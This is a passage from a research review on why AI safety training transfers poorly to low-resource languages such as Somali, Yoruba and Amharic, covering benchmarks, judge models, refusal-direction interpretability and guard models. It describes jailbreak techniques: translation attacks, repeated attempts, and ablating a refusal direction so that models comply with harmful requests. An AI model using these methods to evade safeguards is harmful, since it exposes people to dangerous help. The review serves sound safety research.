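Dahir also sent the models 50 harmless Somali requests, to see whether they could use the language at all.

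| Model | On topic | Helpful | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 32% | 4% |
| Aya-23-8B | 22% | 2% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 12% |

Three of the models were practically useless in Somali, so their unclear replies to harmful requests don't show much about their safety training. Aya refused 34% of the harmless requests and 5% of the harmful ones, which suggests that its refusals in Somali had little to do with whether a request was harmful.

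The gaps are too large to be due to chance, but nobody has independently checked the labels. Dahir alone verified the translations, reviewed the judge's work and graded the harmless test. Three of the models also ran in compressed versions, which may have damaged their Somali more than their English, widening the gaps.

### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu and colleagues wrote or adapted 400 requests about abuse, dangerous instructions, political manipulation and ethnic stereotypes, many of them specific to Nigeria. They sent the requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers of each language, rather than a judge model, decided whether a reply was harmful and, separately, whether it showed that the model had understood the request. The published rates come from a sample of 2,160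 replies, or about 120 for each model in each language. The table shows three of the models.

| Model | Language | Refused | Harmful | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | English | 47% | 18% | 50% |
| | Yoruba | 1% | 41% | 72% |
| | Pidgin | 37% | 23% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 69% | 13% | 98% |
| | Yoruba | 55% | 6% | 92% |
| | Pidgin | 67% | 12% | 98% |
| Qwen3-32B | English | 34% | 13% | 99% |
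| | Yoruba | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| | Pidgin | 27% | 28% | 87% |

GPT-4o mini's refusal rate fell by 46 percentage points in Yoruba, and its rate of harmful answers rose by 23 points. Harmful answers therefore account for about half of the lost refusals. Poor comprehension probably explains part of the rest, since the annotators judged that the model failed to understand 28% of the Yoruba requests.

However, according to the comprehension scores, GPT-4o mini understood Yoruba better than English, which is hard to believe. Its refusal and comprehension rates in English add up to 97%, so the annotators may have marked most of its refusals as failures to understand. They can't have done the same for Gemini, whose two rates add up to 167%. GPT-4o mini hardly ever refused in Yoruba, so its Yoruba score is more reliable than the comparison between its Yoruba and English scores.

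In Yoruba, Qwen3-32B had the lowest rate of harmful answers of any model, at 1%, but it understood only 8% of the requests. In Pidgin it understood 87%, and its rate of harmful answers was 28%, about twice the English rate. This resembles the invented example, except that it compares two languages rather than two versions of a model.

Gemini 2.0 Flash shows that a model can understand more requests without giving more harmful answers. It understood 92% of the Yoruba requests and gave harmful answers to 6%. Anyanwu and colleagues couldn't determine which part of Google's training produced this result.

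Harmful compliance and unusable output can also overlap. The annotators marked 11% of Llama-3.1-8B's Yoruba replies as harmful but only 8% as showing comprehension. The model sometimes repeated the request word for word, including any slur it contained, even when the reply showed no comprehension.

### Successful attacks with useless answers

A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to answer a forbidden request, and many papers report that their jailbreaks nearly always work. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argued that many of these successes produce nothing an attacker could use. One of their examples was the translation attack by Yong and colleagues, who had reported a 43% success rate for GPT-4 in Scots Gaelic and printed the start of an answer about explosives. When Souly and colleagues repeated that request and read the full answers, they found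 only vague advice with no usable information. They checked only one request, so their result can't show how many of the other successes were also useless to an attacker.

Their alternative is to grade how useful an answer is. A judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal (*r* = 1 if it is, 0 if not) and rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is, from 1 to 5:

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

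Scores range from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a detailed and convincing answer. A vague answer with ratings of 2 and 3 scores 0.375. Souly and colleagues compared several grading methods with human ratings of 1,361 answers. Searching for refusal phrases and counting every other answer as a success overestimated harm by 0.48 on average. Their own method overestimated it by 0.01.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, applied both kinds of grading to low-resource languages. They translated 50 harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and sent them to three small open models. They counted a request as a success if any of the four replies passed. The success rate was 96.0% by the refusal-phrase method and 2.7% by the StrongREJECT criteria. Translation was the most effective of eight jailbreaks by the first method and the least effective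 by the second. The team also inspected 50 replies from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

The 2.7% figure shouldn't reassure anyone about current assistants. Two of the three models date from 2023, and models of that size and age write very poor Zulu or Guarani. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't have people validate their judge model in this setting.

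The StrongREJECT score has a limitation too, because it gives zero to both refusals and garbled replies. In the invented example, 75 of the 100 replies would score zero, although the model refused only 20 requests. The score is suitable for estimating how much help an attacker gets today, but not whether the model would still withhold that help if it wrote the language better.

Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks which make models more willing to answer tend to make their answers worse. They tested the jailbreaks on a model without safety training, whose willingness to answer could not change, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. An attacker who uses a language the model barely knows also gets worse answers. The most useful language for an attacker is therefore probably one that the model writes well but in which its safety training is weak.

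Most tests also count one reply per request, but an attacker can keep trying. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, 90 attempts have about a 60% chance of producing at least one. A model that usually garbles its replies could still give a clear harmful answer to someone who keeps asking.

### Can a judge model read the replies?

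Judge models may refuse to grade harmful text, or they may misread the language. Azime and colleagues tried three judges before choosing one for their African-language test, which found the same confusion between refusal and incoherence. The table shows how often each judge failed to grade replies to unsafe requests.

| Judge model | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63% | 71% |
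| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Dropping the ungraded replies would remove much of what the test was supposed to measure. With Gemini as the grader, it would also remove far more replies in African languages than in English, which would distort the comparison. Azime and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader. In the Somali test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to grade 34 replies, 22 of them in Somali, and Dahir labelled them by hand.

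Misreading by the judge is harder to notice. Dahir agreed with the judge on all 74 replies that could be compared, but attributes this to the labels being easy, since gibberish looks nothing like a short refusal. For Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba, human reviewers agreed with 87% to 96% of the judgements that Azime and colleagues collected, and Yoruba had the lowest rate. These reviewers were assessing the judge's labels, which may produce more agreement than labelling from scratch.

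Other checks found that agreement between judges and people varied more. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges matched people more than 85% of the time in most languages, but matched them less often and less consistently in Igbo. *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of South Asian languages, reports a kappa of about 0.64 between its judge and bilingual reviewers, which leaves considerable disagreement. For *TukaBench*, native speakers labelled 1,500 replies in six African languages, and they agreed less with the judge in languages with fewer resources and in less widely supported scripts.

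Even a small error rate matters when most replies are unclear. If a judge had wrongly labelled a tenth of Llama's 81 unclear Somali replies as harmful, the count of harmful answers would have risen from 12 to 20. Yet many researchers don't check for such errors. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of 33 papers on multilingual or low-resource settings, found that researchers commonly rely on a single judge and tend to trust it too much.

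### Faulty translation

A garbled reply may also be a reasonable response to a request that machine translation has garbled. On average, machine translation seems to make little difference to the rate of harmful answers. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* reports unsafe replies to 11.15% of machine-translated requests and 10.19% of human-translated ones. But an average can hide a language that the software translates badly, and the models tested are now old.

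Google Translate doesn't reliably preserve the marks used in the spelling of Yoruba, a tonal language. Akinode and colleagues therefore used a different model to translate the Yoruba requests in *TukaBench*. They avoided commercial chat models because these often refused to translate harmful requests. Two translators for each language then corrected the machine translations.

Translation can also distort the replies. Nguyen and colleagues translated replies into English before grading them. Translation software can turn broken Zulu into plausible English, or a clear answer into nonsense, and the judge never sees the original. If the judge is also a machine, errors can go unnoticed. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports that 24% of replies to one group of Yoruba requests were unsafe, but that was only six replies, and no Yoruba speaker had checked them.

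### Newer models write these languages better

Fluency has improved, so garbled output may be a temporary problem of small or old models. Azime and colleagues used a judge model to score replies in ten African languages. GPT-5.6 Luna got 86 out of 100 for language and 97 for safety, compared with 8 and 32 for Llama-3.1-8B. The judge came from the same company as GPT-5.6 Luna, which may have raised that model's scores, but bias is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

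*TukaBench* covers several generations of models, so it can show what replaced the unusable output.

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Refused, African languages | Unusable, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% | 38.1% | 17.8% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 23.5% | 60.7% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 83.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 43.4% | 24.0% |

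Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2, unusable output fell from 44% to 8%, and refusals rose by much more than unusable output fell. Harmful answers also fell. For OpenAI's models, greater fluency came with better safety, as in the more encouraging rows of the invented example. The versions differ in many other ways, so fluency alone may not explain the improvement.

However, GPT-3.5 gave slightly fewer harmful answers in African languages than in English, while GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers was seven percentage points higher in African languages. This gap may have existed all along, hidden by the garbled replies. It shrank with GPT-5.2 but didn't disappear. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, gave harmful answers more than twice as often in African languages as in English, so newer models don't all follow OpenAI's pattern.

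The "unusable" label also becomes less clear as models improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro received it for 44% of its replies in African languages and 22% of its replies in English, which it writes well. Some of those replies were probably evasive answers, which are closer to refusals than to gibberish.

Better comprehension of a language doesn't by itself make a model's answers in that language safer. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (Habib, Habib and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on Bangla insults. When the models reasoned step by step, they interpreted the insults correctly about 95% of the time but also used them in 96% of cases.

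Fluent replies can also harm people who ask for help in good faith. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) examined how assistants respond in several languages to coercive control, a pattern of domination by an abusive partner. In Hindi and Chinese, most of the harm came from replies in which the assistants complied, so a count of refusals would have missed it. A woman who gets gibberish knows to ask elsewhere, but she has less reason to doubt a fluent reply.

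## Why does refusal learned in English carry over so poorly?

A model may answer a harmful request in Amharic because it learned from too little Amharic text to recognise the harm. It may also recognise the harm but answer anyway, because safety training linked recognition to refusal mainly in English. The user sees the same answer in both cases, so refusal rates don't show which failure occurred.

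A model may fail to refuse a harmful request because it doesn't recognise harm in that language, or because it recognises the harm but doesn't act on it. In the first case, the model has to learn the language better, which takes text that hardly exists for Tigrinya or Dinka. In the second, a few dozen examples may be enough to adjust the model. To find out which failure they are dealing with, researchers compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. "Recognition" here means only that the two sets of activations differ consistently, not that the model understands why a request is dangerous.

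### Reading harm from a model's activations

The usual tool is the harmfulness direction, v, which is the difference between a layer's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts, scaled to length one. A new prompt with activations h gets a harmfulness score, which is its projection onto v. To calculate it, multiply each number in h by the matching number in v and add up the results:

s = h · v

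Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the harmful average is (5, 3) and the harmless average is (1, 0), the difference is (4, 3). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0.6). The harmful average scores 5.8 and the harmless average 0.8. A new prompt with activations (4, 2) scores 4.4, so it resembles the harmful prompts more than the harmless ones.

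Researchers can also change the activations while the model writes its reply:

Removing the direction: h′ = h − s v

Adding the direction: h′ = h + λ v

Removing the direction lowers the new prompt's score from 4.4 to zero, and adding it with λ = 2 raises the score to 6.4. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that chat models stopped refusing many harmful requests after the direction was removed and refused harmless ones after it was added. Describing refusal with a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

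*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) extended the method to 14 languages. Removing the English direction made models comply with harmful requests in all the others. In Yoruba, Gemma-2-9B already complied with 57% of these requests, and removal raised this to 87%. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well as the English one, so the internal mechanism for refusal seems to be largely the same across these languages. Wang and colleagues therefore attributed the safety gap to how well models recognise harmful prompts. They found that outside English, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts are often too close together to produce a strong signal.

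### A signal that is present but too low

Aziz and colleagues tested that explanation on a wider set of languages, including Amharic and Burmese. They calculated one harmfulness direction from activations pooled across ten well-resourced languages. Removing it reduced refusals most at layer 15 in Qwen, layer 20 in Gemma and layer 10 in Llama. At those layers, removing it cut refusals of harmful requests in the well-resourced languages to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in Gemma and Llama.

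Next they scored prompts in the other languages along the same direction. They measured how well the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts using the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, and even the lowest was far above 0.5. The scores separated the two kinds of prompt even where the model almost never refused, as with Qwen in Amharic.

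In all three models, though, harmful prompts in the low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in the well-resourced ones, so fewer reached the range in which the model refuses. When Aziz and colleagues added the direction back, many of the refusals returned, but the low-resource languages needed more of it.

A cut-off that works in English is therefore too high for Amharic. Adjusting it with one or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language often clearly improved prompt classification.

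### Is it really harm that the models recognise?

The harmful red-teaming requests and harmless everyday instructions in this experiment differed in subject and vocabulary as well as intent, so a model could tell them apart by reacting to a few words associated with crime.

There is reason to suspect this in Amharic, because the models have little command of the language. Aziz and colleagues also gave them a translated general-knowledge exam with four options per question. The three models answered 23% to 30% of the Amharic questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

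A harder test uses pairs of requests that differ only in the harmful part. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) wrote a harmless version of each of 385 harmful requests, keeping its structure and length. They translated the pairs into 17 other languages and trained classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests using the activations of three small open models. The AUC was at least 0.85 in every language group except the one with the least data. In that group, the AUC for Yoruba and Zulu fell close to 0.5, or chance, in the later layers.

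Aziz and colleagues had found a usable signal in Yoruba with their easier prompts. The models may therefore detect the topic of a Yoruba request more reliably than its writer's intent. If so, each explanation is right about some languages, and both can apply to the same language. Ifebi and colleagues did not include Amharic or Burmese, so it is unclear how well recognition in those languages would hold up with matched pairs.

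Matched pairs give a more encouraging result in Indian languages. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) examined Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. They calculated a harmfulness direction for English and for each of five Indian languages, then compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. In the middle of the network, the English direction had a similarity of about 0.9 with the Indian ones. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts was 59% to 67% as large in the Indian languages as in English.

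The activations that produce refusal change much later in the network, and in a direction almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. In the middle layers, English and the Indian languages shared many of the sub-networks most closely associated with harm, but by the last layer they shared almost none. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that this is how refusal can fail in one language while the model recognizes harm in all of them. When they added the harmfulness direction at every step of the reply, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. The result shows that a model can recognize harm and still fail to refuse, but these languages have far more text than Amharic, so it doesn't show how common this failure is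 in languages with less text.

### Steering with 32 examples

If the signal is present but low, raising it should restore refusals. Adding the direction to every prompt would also make the model refuse harmless requests, so Aziz and colleagues built a method that decides case by case:

1. They calculate a harmfulness direction for each of the ten well-resourced languages, and describe every prompt by its position along all ten.
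2. They train a small classifier on these positions, using examples from the ten languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language.
3. If the classifier labels a new prompt harmful, they add the pooled direction to the activations. If it labels the prompt harmless, they remove the direction.

The amount they add is the gap between the upper quartile of the harmful scores and the lower quartile of the harmless ones in well-resourced languages. The model's weights stay the same, and replies take only 1% to 2% longer.

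The team compared its method with two earlier ones, CAST and AdaSteer, which it adapted to the same data. Selectivity is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones, in percentage points. The table gives averages for three models and six low-resource languages.

| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.9% | 9.8% | about 34 |
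| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |
| Aziz and colleagues | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |

CAST was no more selective than not steering the models at all, because it added about as many wrong refusals as right ones. The 6.8 for AdaSteer understates its selectivity, which averages about 29 with the data its own developers released. That is still lower than without steering.

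The averages hide large differences between languages and models.

| | Harmful refused, before | Harmful refused, after | Harmless refused, before | Harmless refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Amharic | 4.4% | 32.2% | 5.4% | 10.4% |
| Llama, Amharic | 9.8% | 32.3% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Gemma, Amharic | 72.7% | 91.6% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Qwen, Burmese | 29.5% | 51.0% | 8.4% | 10.8% |
| Llama, Burmese | 40.2% | 46.7% | 8.0% | 7.2% |
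| Gemma, Burmese | 54.9% | 85.1% | 3.8% | 5.8% |

Gemma, already the best of the three models, refused harmful requests in Amharic almost as often as in English. Qwen and Llama still failed to refuse two-thirds of the harmful Amharic requests.

The target-language examples mattered most for Llama. Steering without them raised the average selectivity of Qwen and Gemma but lowered Llama's from 26.6 to 19.0, while adding them brought Llama's to 41.5. For Gemma, examples from one low-resource language worked almost as well for classifying prompts in another, though they transferred less well in Llama. The Gemma result is promising for languages such as Tigrinya, in which even 32 good examples may be hard to find, but the team did not test Tigrinya.

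The remaining failures help to separate the two explanations. In Gemma, the classifier had mistaken 94% of the harmful requests that still got through for harmless ones. In Qwen, the classifier had labelled 68% of such requests correctly and the method had added the direction, but the model answered anyway. The extreme case is Amharic in Qwen, where the classifier identified 84% of the harmful requests, but the model still didn't refuse more than half of all harmful requests with the direction in place.

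Raising the signal is therefore not always enough. Some of these replies may also have been garbled text, which the judge model was instructed to count as a failure to refuse. A model that can barely write Amharic may be unable to produce a recognisable refusal in it, however strong the signal is.

### How much of the English signal survives

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, which covers Twi (a language of Ghana), Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of a set of harmful English questions and wrote a localised version of each question.

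The team calculated an English difference vector, r_en, by subtracting the average activations for harmless English prompts from the average for harmful ones. They did the same in each of the other languages to get r_L, and then measured how much of the English vector the second one contained:

retained share = (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

The retained share would be 100% if harmfulness changed the activations in Hausa exactly as it does in English, and zero if it changed them in an unrelated direction. A negative share means that the change partly runs the opposite way. The table gives the results for the literal translations at layer 16.

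| | Mistral | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the 12 values are below 10%, and six are negative. The exception is Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. Localised prompts gave similar results, with the same exception. Oppong and colleagues conclude that their results count against a representation of harm that works in every language.

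A low retained share can mean that the activations for harmful and harmless prompts hardly differ, or that they differ in a different direction from English. Dividing the retained share by the cosine similarity between r_L and r_en, which the paper also reports, gives the length of r_L relative to r_en. In the four languages, r_L is between about 28% and 60% as long as r_en. So the activations do differ in these languages, but mostly in directions other than the English one.

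How far this affects behaviour is less certain. The team calculated the probability that a model would begin its reply with a phrase from a list of standard refusals. This probability averaged about 1%. It was highest in Hausa, at 3.6%, although Hausa had retained almost none of the English signal. In Swahili it was 0.2%. A model can refuse in words that are not on the list, so these figures may understate how often models refuse, and by different amounts in each language.

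### Do the two studies conflict?

Aziz and colleagues found that a direction from well-resourced languages still separates harmful from harmless prompts in Amharic. Oppong and colleagues found that almost none of the English signal remains in Amharic. Both results can be true because Aziz's team measured how well the two groups of prompts separate, while Oppong's team measured how far apart they are on the English scale.

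Suppose the English difference vector has a length of 10, so harmful prompts score 10 points higher on average than harmless ones. In another language, the averages are only 0.8 points apart along the same direction, and the scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3.

Retained share = (10 × 0.8) / (10 × 10) = 8%

AUC = Φ(0.8 / (0.3 × √2)) ≈ Φ(1.89) ≈ 0.97

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The language retains 8% of the signal, but a harmful prompt still outscores a harmless one 97% of the time. The AUC is high because the gap is large compared with the spread.

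Suppose that harmless prompts score 0 on average in both languages and that the model refuses when the score passes 5. It would refuse the typical harmful prompt in English but practically none in the other language, where harmful prompts would score around 0.8. Moving the cut-off to 0.4 would put about 91% of each kind of prompt in that language on the correct side. Aziz and colleagues describe this pattern, which would also produce the low values that Oppong and colleagues report.

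The example can't account for the negative values. A retained share of −7.4%, as for Amharic in Llama, would put the harmful average 0.74 points below the harmless one. With the same spread, the AUC would be about 0.04, so harmless prompts would nearly always score higher than harmful ones. But Aziz and colleagues found an AUC well above 0.5 for Amharic in the same version of Llama. The studies' results do conflict here, and the difference must come from how they were measured.

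| | Aziz and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 15 in Qwen, 10 in Llama | 16 in both |
| Source of the direction | ten well-resourced languages | English only |
| Harmful prompts | machine translations | machine translations corrected by native speakers, and localised versions |
| Harmless prompts | the same everyday instructions in every language | separate datasets for English, Twi and Amharic, and a fourth for Hausa and Swahili |
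| Changes to the activations | added and removed the direction | none |

How closely refusal directions align across languages can vary greatly by layer. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, studied Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in a larger Qwen model. At layer 30, which suited English best, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, but the two were much better aligned at around layers 35 to 40. Tajik aligned best at around layers 20 to 25. A study of one layer can therefore miss alignment at another. This could explain part of the disagreement over Llama, where the teams used layers 10 and 16, but it is less likely to explain the results for Qwen, where they used neighbouring layers.

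The choice of harmless prompts is probably a bigger problem. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same sentences everywhere, so subject and style stayed roughly constant across languages. Oppong and colleagues took their harmless prompts from a different dataset for nearly every language. When they subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one, the result included any difference in length, topic or style between the two datasets, as well as the difference in harm. If those other differences vary by language, the vectors will point in different directions even if the model represents harm the same way in each language. This could easily produce negative values.

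Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that tokenisation may cause distortion, particularly in Amharic. Applying both measures to the same prompts at every layer would be the obvious way to settle the matter, but neither team did so.

For now, Aziz and colleagues provide the stronger evidence on whether a usable signal exists, because they changed the activations and saw refusals return. Even with their method, though, two of three models failed to refuse most harmful Amharic requests. Similarly, Ivanova found that adding the English direction reduced compliance with harmful requests from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Harmful and harmless prompts also formed much less distinct groups in Bashkir and Tajik than in English. In the languages with the weakest safeguards, models seem to be worse both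 at recognizing harmful requests and at refusing the ones they recognize.

All these experiments used open models, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters, because researchers need access to the activations. Outside researchers lack that access for GPT and Claude, so it is unknown whether those models' failures to refuse have the same causes.

### Reward models that guess

The activations show where refusal fails but not how training caused this. One likely cause is the reward model, which developers train on human comparisons of replies. During safety training, it scores the assistant's replies, and the assistant is adjusted to produce replies that score higher. *Relic* (2025) notes that nearly all openly available reward models learned from comparisons in well-resourced languages.

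*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models pick the better of two replies 63% to 66% of the time in well-resourced languages, but only 49% to 50% in low-resource ones, which is no better than guessing. A reward model with 65% accuracy still moves the assistant in the right direction on balance, because right adjustments outnumber wrong ones, but at 50% they cancel out. An assistant trained in Hausa with a reward model that is right half the time would learn little about refusing in Hausa, and would have to rely on what carried over from English.

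*The Language Barrier* (2024) reports the share of harmful replies from Meta's Llama 2 before and after safety training. Its researchers also did their own training run.

| | Well-resourced languages | Low-resource languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 points |
| After Meta's safety training | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 points |
| After the researchers' own training | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 points |

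The gap hardly existed before safety training. It opened because the training helped low-resource languages less than well-resourced ones. After Meta's training, harmful replies fell by 42 points in the well-resourced languages and by 23 points in the others, so more than half of the benefit carried over. These figures, from Lucas and colleagues, don't support their stronger claim that this kind of training is "structurally ineffective" for low-resource languages.

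*The Language Barrier* also found that training directly on low-resource languages brought little or no improvement, and traced this to how little text in those languages the models had first learned from. A reward model is a language model too, so it may understand Hausa too poorly to score replies better than at random. In that case, the reward model's failure to recognize harmful replies leads to the assistant's failure to refuse. Lucas and colleagues say that the reward-model figures rest mainly on this one study and need independent replication. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and current reward models may be more accurate.

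### Safety lost while learning a language

The other likely cause is further training of a finished assistant to improve its performance in a new language. For universities, start-ups and aid organisations, this is often the only affordable way to get a model that writes usable Hausa or Amharic. But Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Upadhayay and Behzadan, which found that this training can weaken a model's safeguards even if all the training data is harmless.

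Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, examined what happens inside a model in such cases. They trained eight chat models further on harmless datasets of general instructions, programming tasks, mathematics problems and medical exam questions, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before the extra training, and with between 34% and 59% after a short run on 1,600 examples of general instructions or programming tasks.

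The team had trained classifiers on the activations of the original models and applied them unchanged to the new versions. At the last word of a request, the classifiers still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions. At the last position before the reply begins, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the other versions. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless ones had not moved. This resembles the downward shift that Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages. Again, the models' activations still distinguished harmful requests, but the models no longer acted on that distinction.

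Training on general instructions weakened refusal in most cases, while training on mathematics and medical questions mostly left it intact. A team building an everyday assistant in Hausa would probably use general instructions, the riskier kind of data. Cao and colleagues did not train their models on new languages, though, so the damage from language adaptation could be larger or smaller than in their experiments, and recognition might be less well preserved.

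Some adapted models have no safeguards to carry over from English. Oppong and colleagues also tested AfriqueQwen-8B, which its developers had trained further on African languages but without any safety training. It answered harmful questions even in English. Anyone who builds a service on such a model has to add the safety training themselves, and in most of these languages they would have to write the training examples first.

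## How well do automated systems detect harmful text in these languages?

If an assistant recognises a harmful request in Amharic but answers it anyway, a guard model could still block the exchange. The guard model only has to label the text, so it doesn't need to write good Amharic. The protection that guard models and social platforms' classifiers provide depends on how accurately they label text in each language.

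### Missed harm and over-flagging

A detector misses harm when it fails to flag a harmful text, and it over-flags when it flags a harmless one. In a conflict, missed harm mainly hurts the people the text targets, such as a family accused in a post of informing for the enemy. Over-flagging hurts people who have good reasons to write about violence, such as a witness describing a massacre or a parent asking how to treat a bullet wound. A community can suffer both errors at once if threats against it stay online and its own reports are removed.

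Most studies summarise a detector's performance in a single number, the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful texts that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test contains 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. Detector A flags 60 of the harmful texts and 20 of the harmless ones, while Detector B flags all 200.

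| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 60/80 = 0.75 | 60/100 = 0.60 | 0.67 | 40 | 20 |
| Detector B | 100/200 = 0.50 | 100/100 = 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 | 100 |

The two detectors have the same F1, usually written as 67, although B is useless. Some researchers therefore use a weighted F1, which averages a detector's score on harmful texts with its score on harmless ones. On that measure A scores 70, B scores 33, and a coin toss would score about 50.

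### Ten African languages

*AfriGuard*, the October 2026 test by Azime and colleagues, covers Amharic, Oromo, Hausa, Igbo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. It has 982 to 1,000 prompts in each language, about half of them harmful. Three native speakers labelled each prompt as safe or unsafe, and all three agreed on 98.8% of prompts on average, with a low of 96.1% for Oromo. The team had asked annotators to recheck their work in languages where agreement was low at first, which raised these figures.

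Agreement was also high because the prompts are easy to tell apart. The team asked for unsafe prompts that were highly dangerous or illegal, and safe ones that were clearly harmless. In one Swahili pair, the safe prompt asks how to register a charity in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and the unsafe one asks for help with a donation scam in the name of the UN refugee agency.

Even so, nearly half of the guard models had a weighted F1 of 53.1 or less in the African languages, little better than chance. Google's ShieldGemma-9B scored 53.1, and the version with three times as many parameters scored lower. General-purpose models did better, although they were not built as detectors. The commercial ones made far fewer errors of both kinds, though DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower in the African languages than in English. The best open model, AfriqueQwen3.5-9B, was adapted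 to African languages and scored 90.6.

The guard models may have scored poorly partly because of how they were tested. Azime and colleagues gave all the models the same kind of instructions, whereas developers usually train a guard to expect a particular format and list of banned content. An operator who used each guard as its developer intended might get better results.

Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful text, while the other guards tended to flag harmless text too often. An advice line using Llama Guard would let more harmful requests through in these languages, and one using a guard that over-flags would turn away more people with ordinary questions.

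A small gap between a model's scores in English and African languages can mean that it does poorly in both. AfriqueQwen3.5-4B did slightly better in the African languages than in English, but its English score was only 41.8. Models that were better at spotting unsafe requests often had larger gaps.

Naming the type of harm was much harder. The two best commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5, averaged an F1 of 54 across ten harm categories in African languages. No guard model averaged more than 33, and many scored below 10. Claude Opus 5 reached 85 on copyright and plagiarism, but no model exceeded 33 on systemic risks, which include sabotage of infrastructure. Part of the difficulty may come from the labels, because some categories overlap. For example, a request to deceive voters could count as political manipulation or as a moral risk, but annotators had to pick one.

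### Detecting harm and answering safely

Azime and colleagues used a judge model to grade replies. A reply counted as safe if it helped with a harmless request, or if it refused or redirected a harmful one. Garbled replies didn't count as safe. The table shows seven of the ten models, with all scores out of 100.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Gap | Language quality, African languages |
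|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 2.1 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 5.1 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 19.0 | 46.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5-9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 22.3 | 46.3 |
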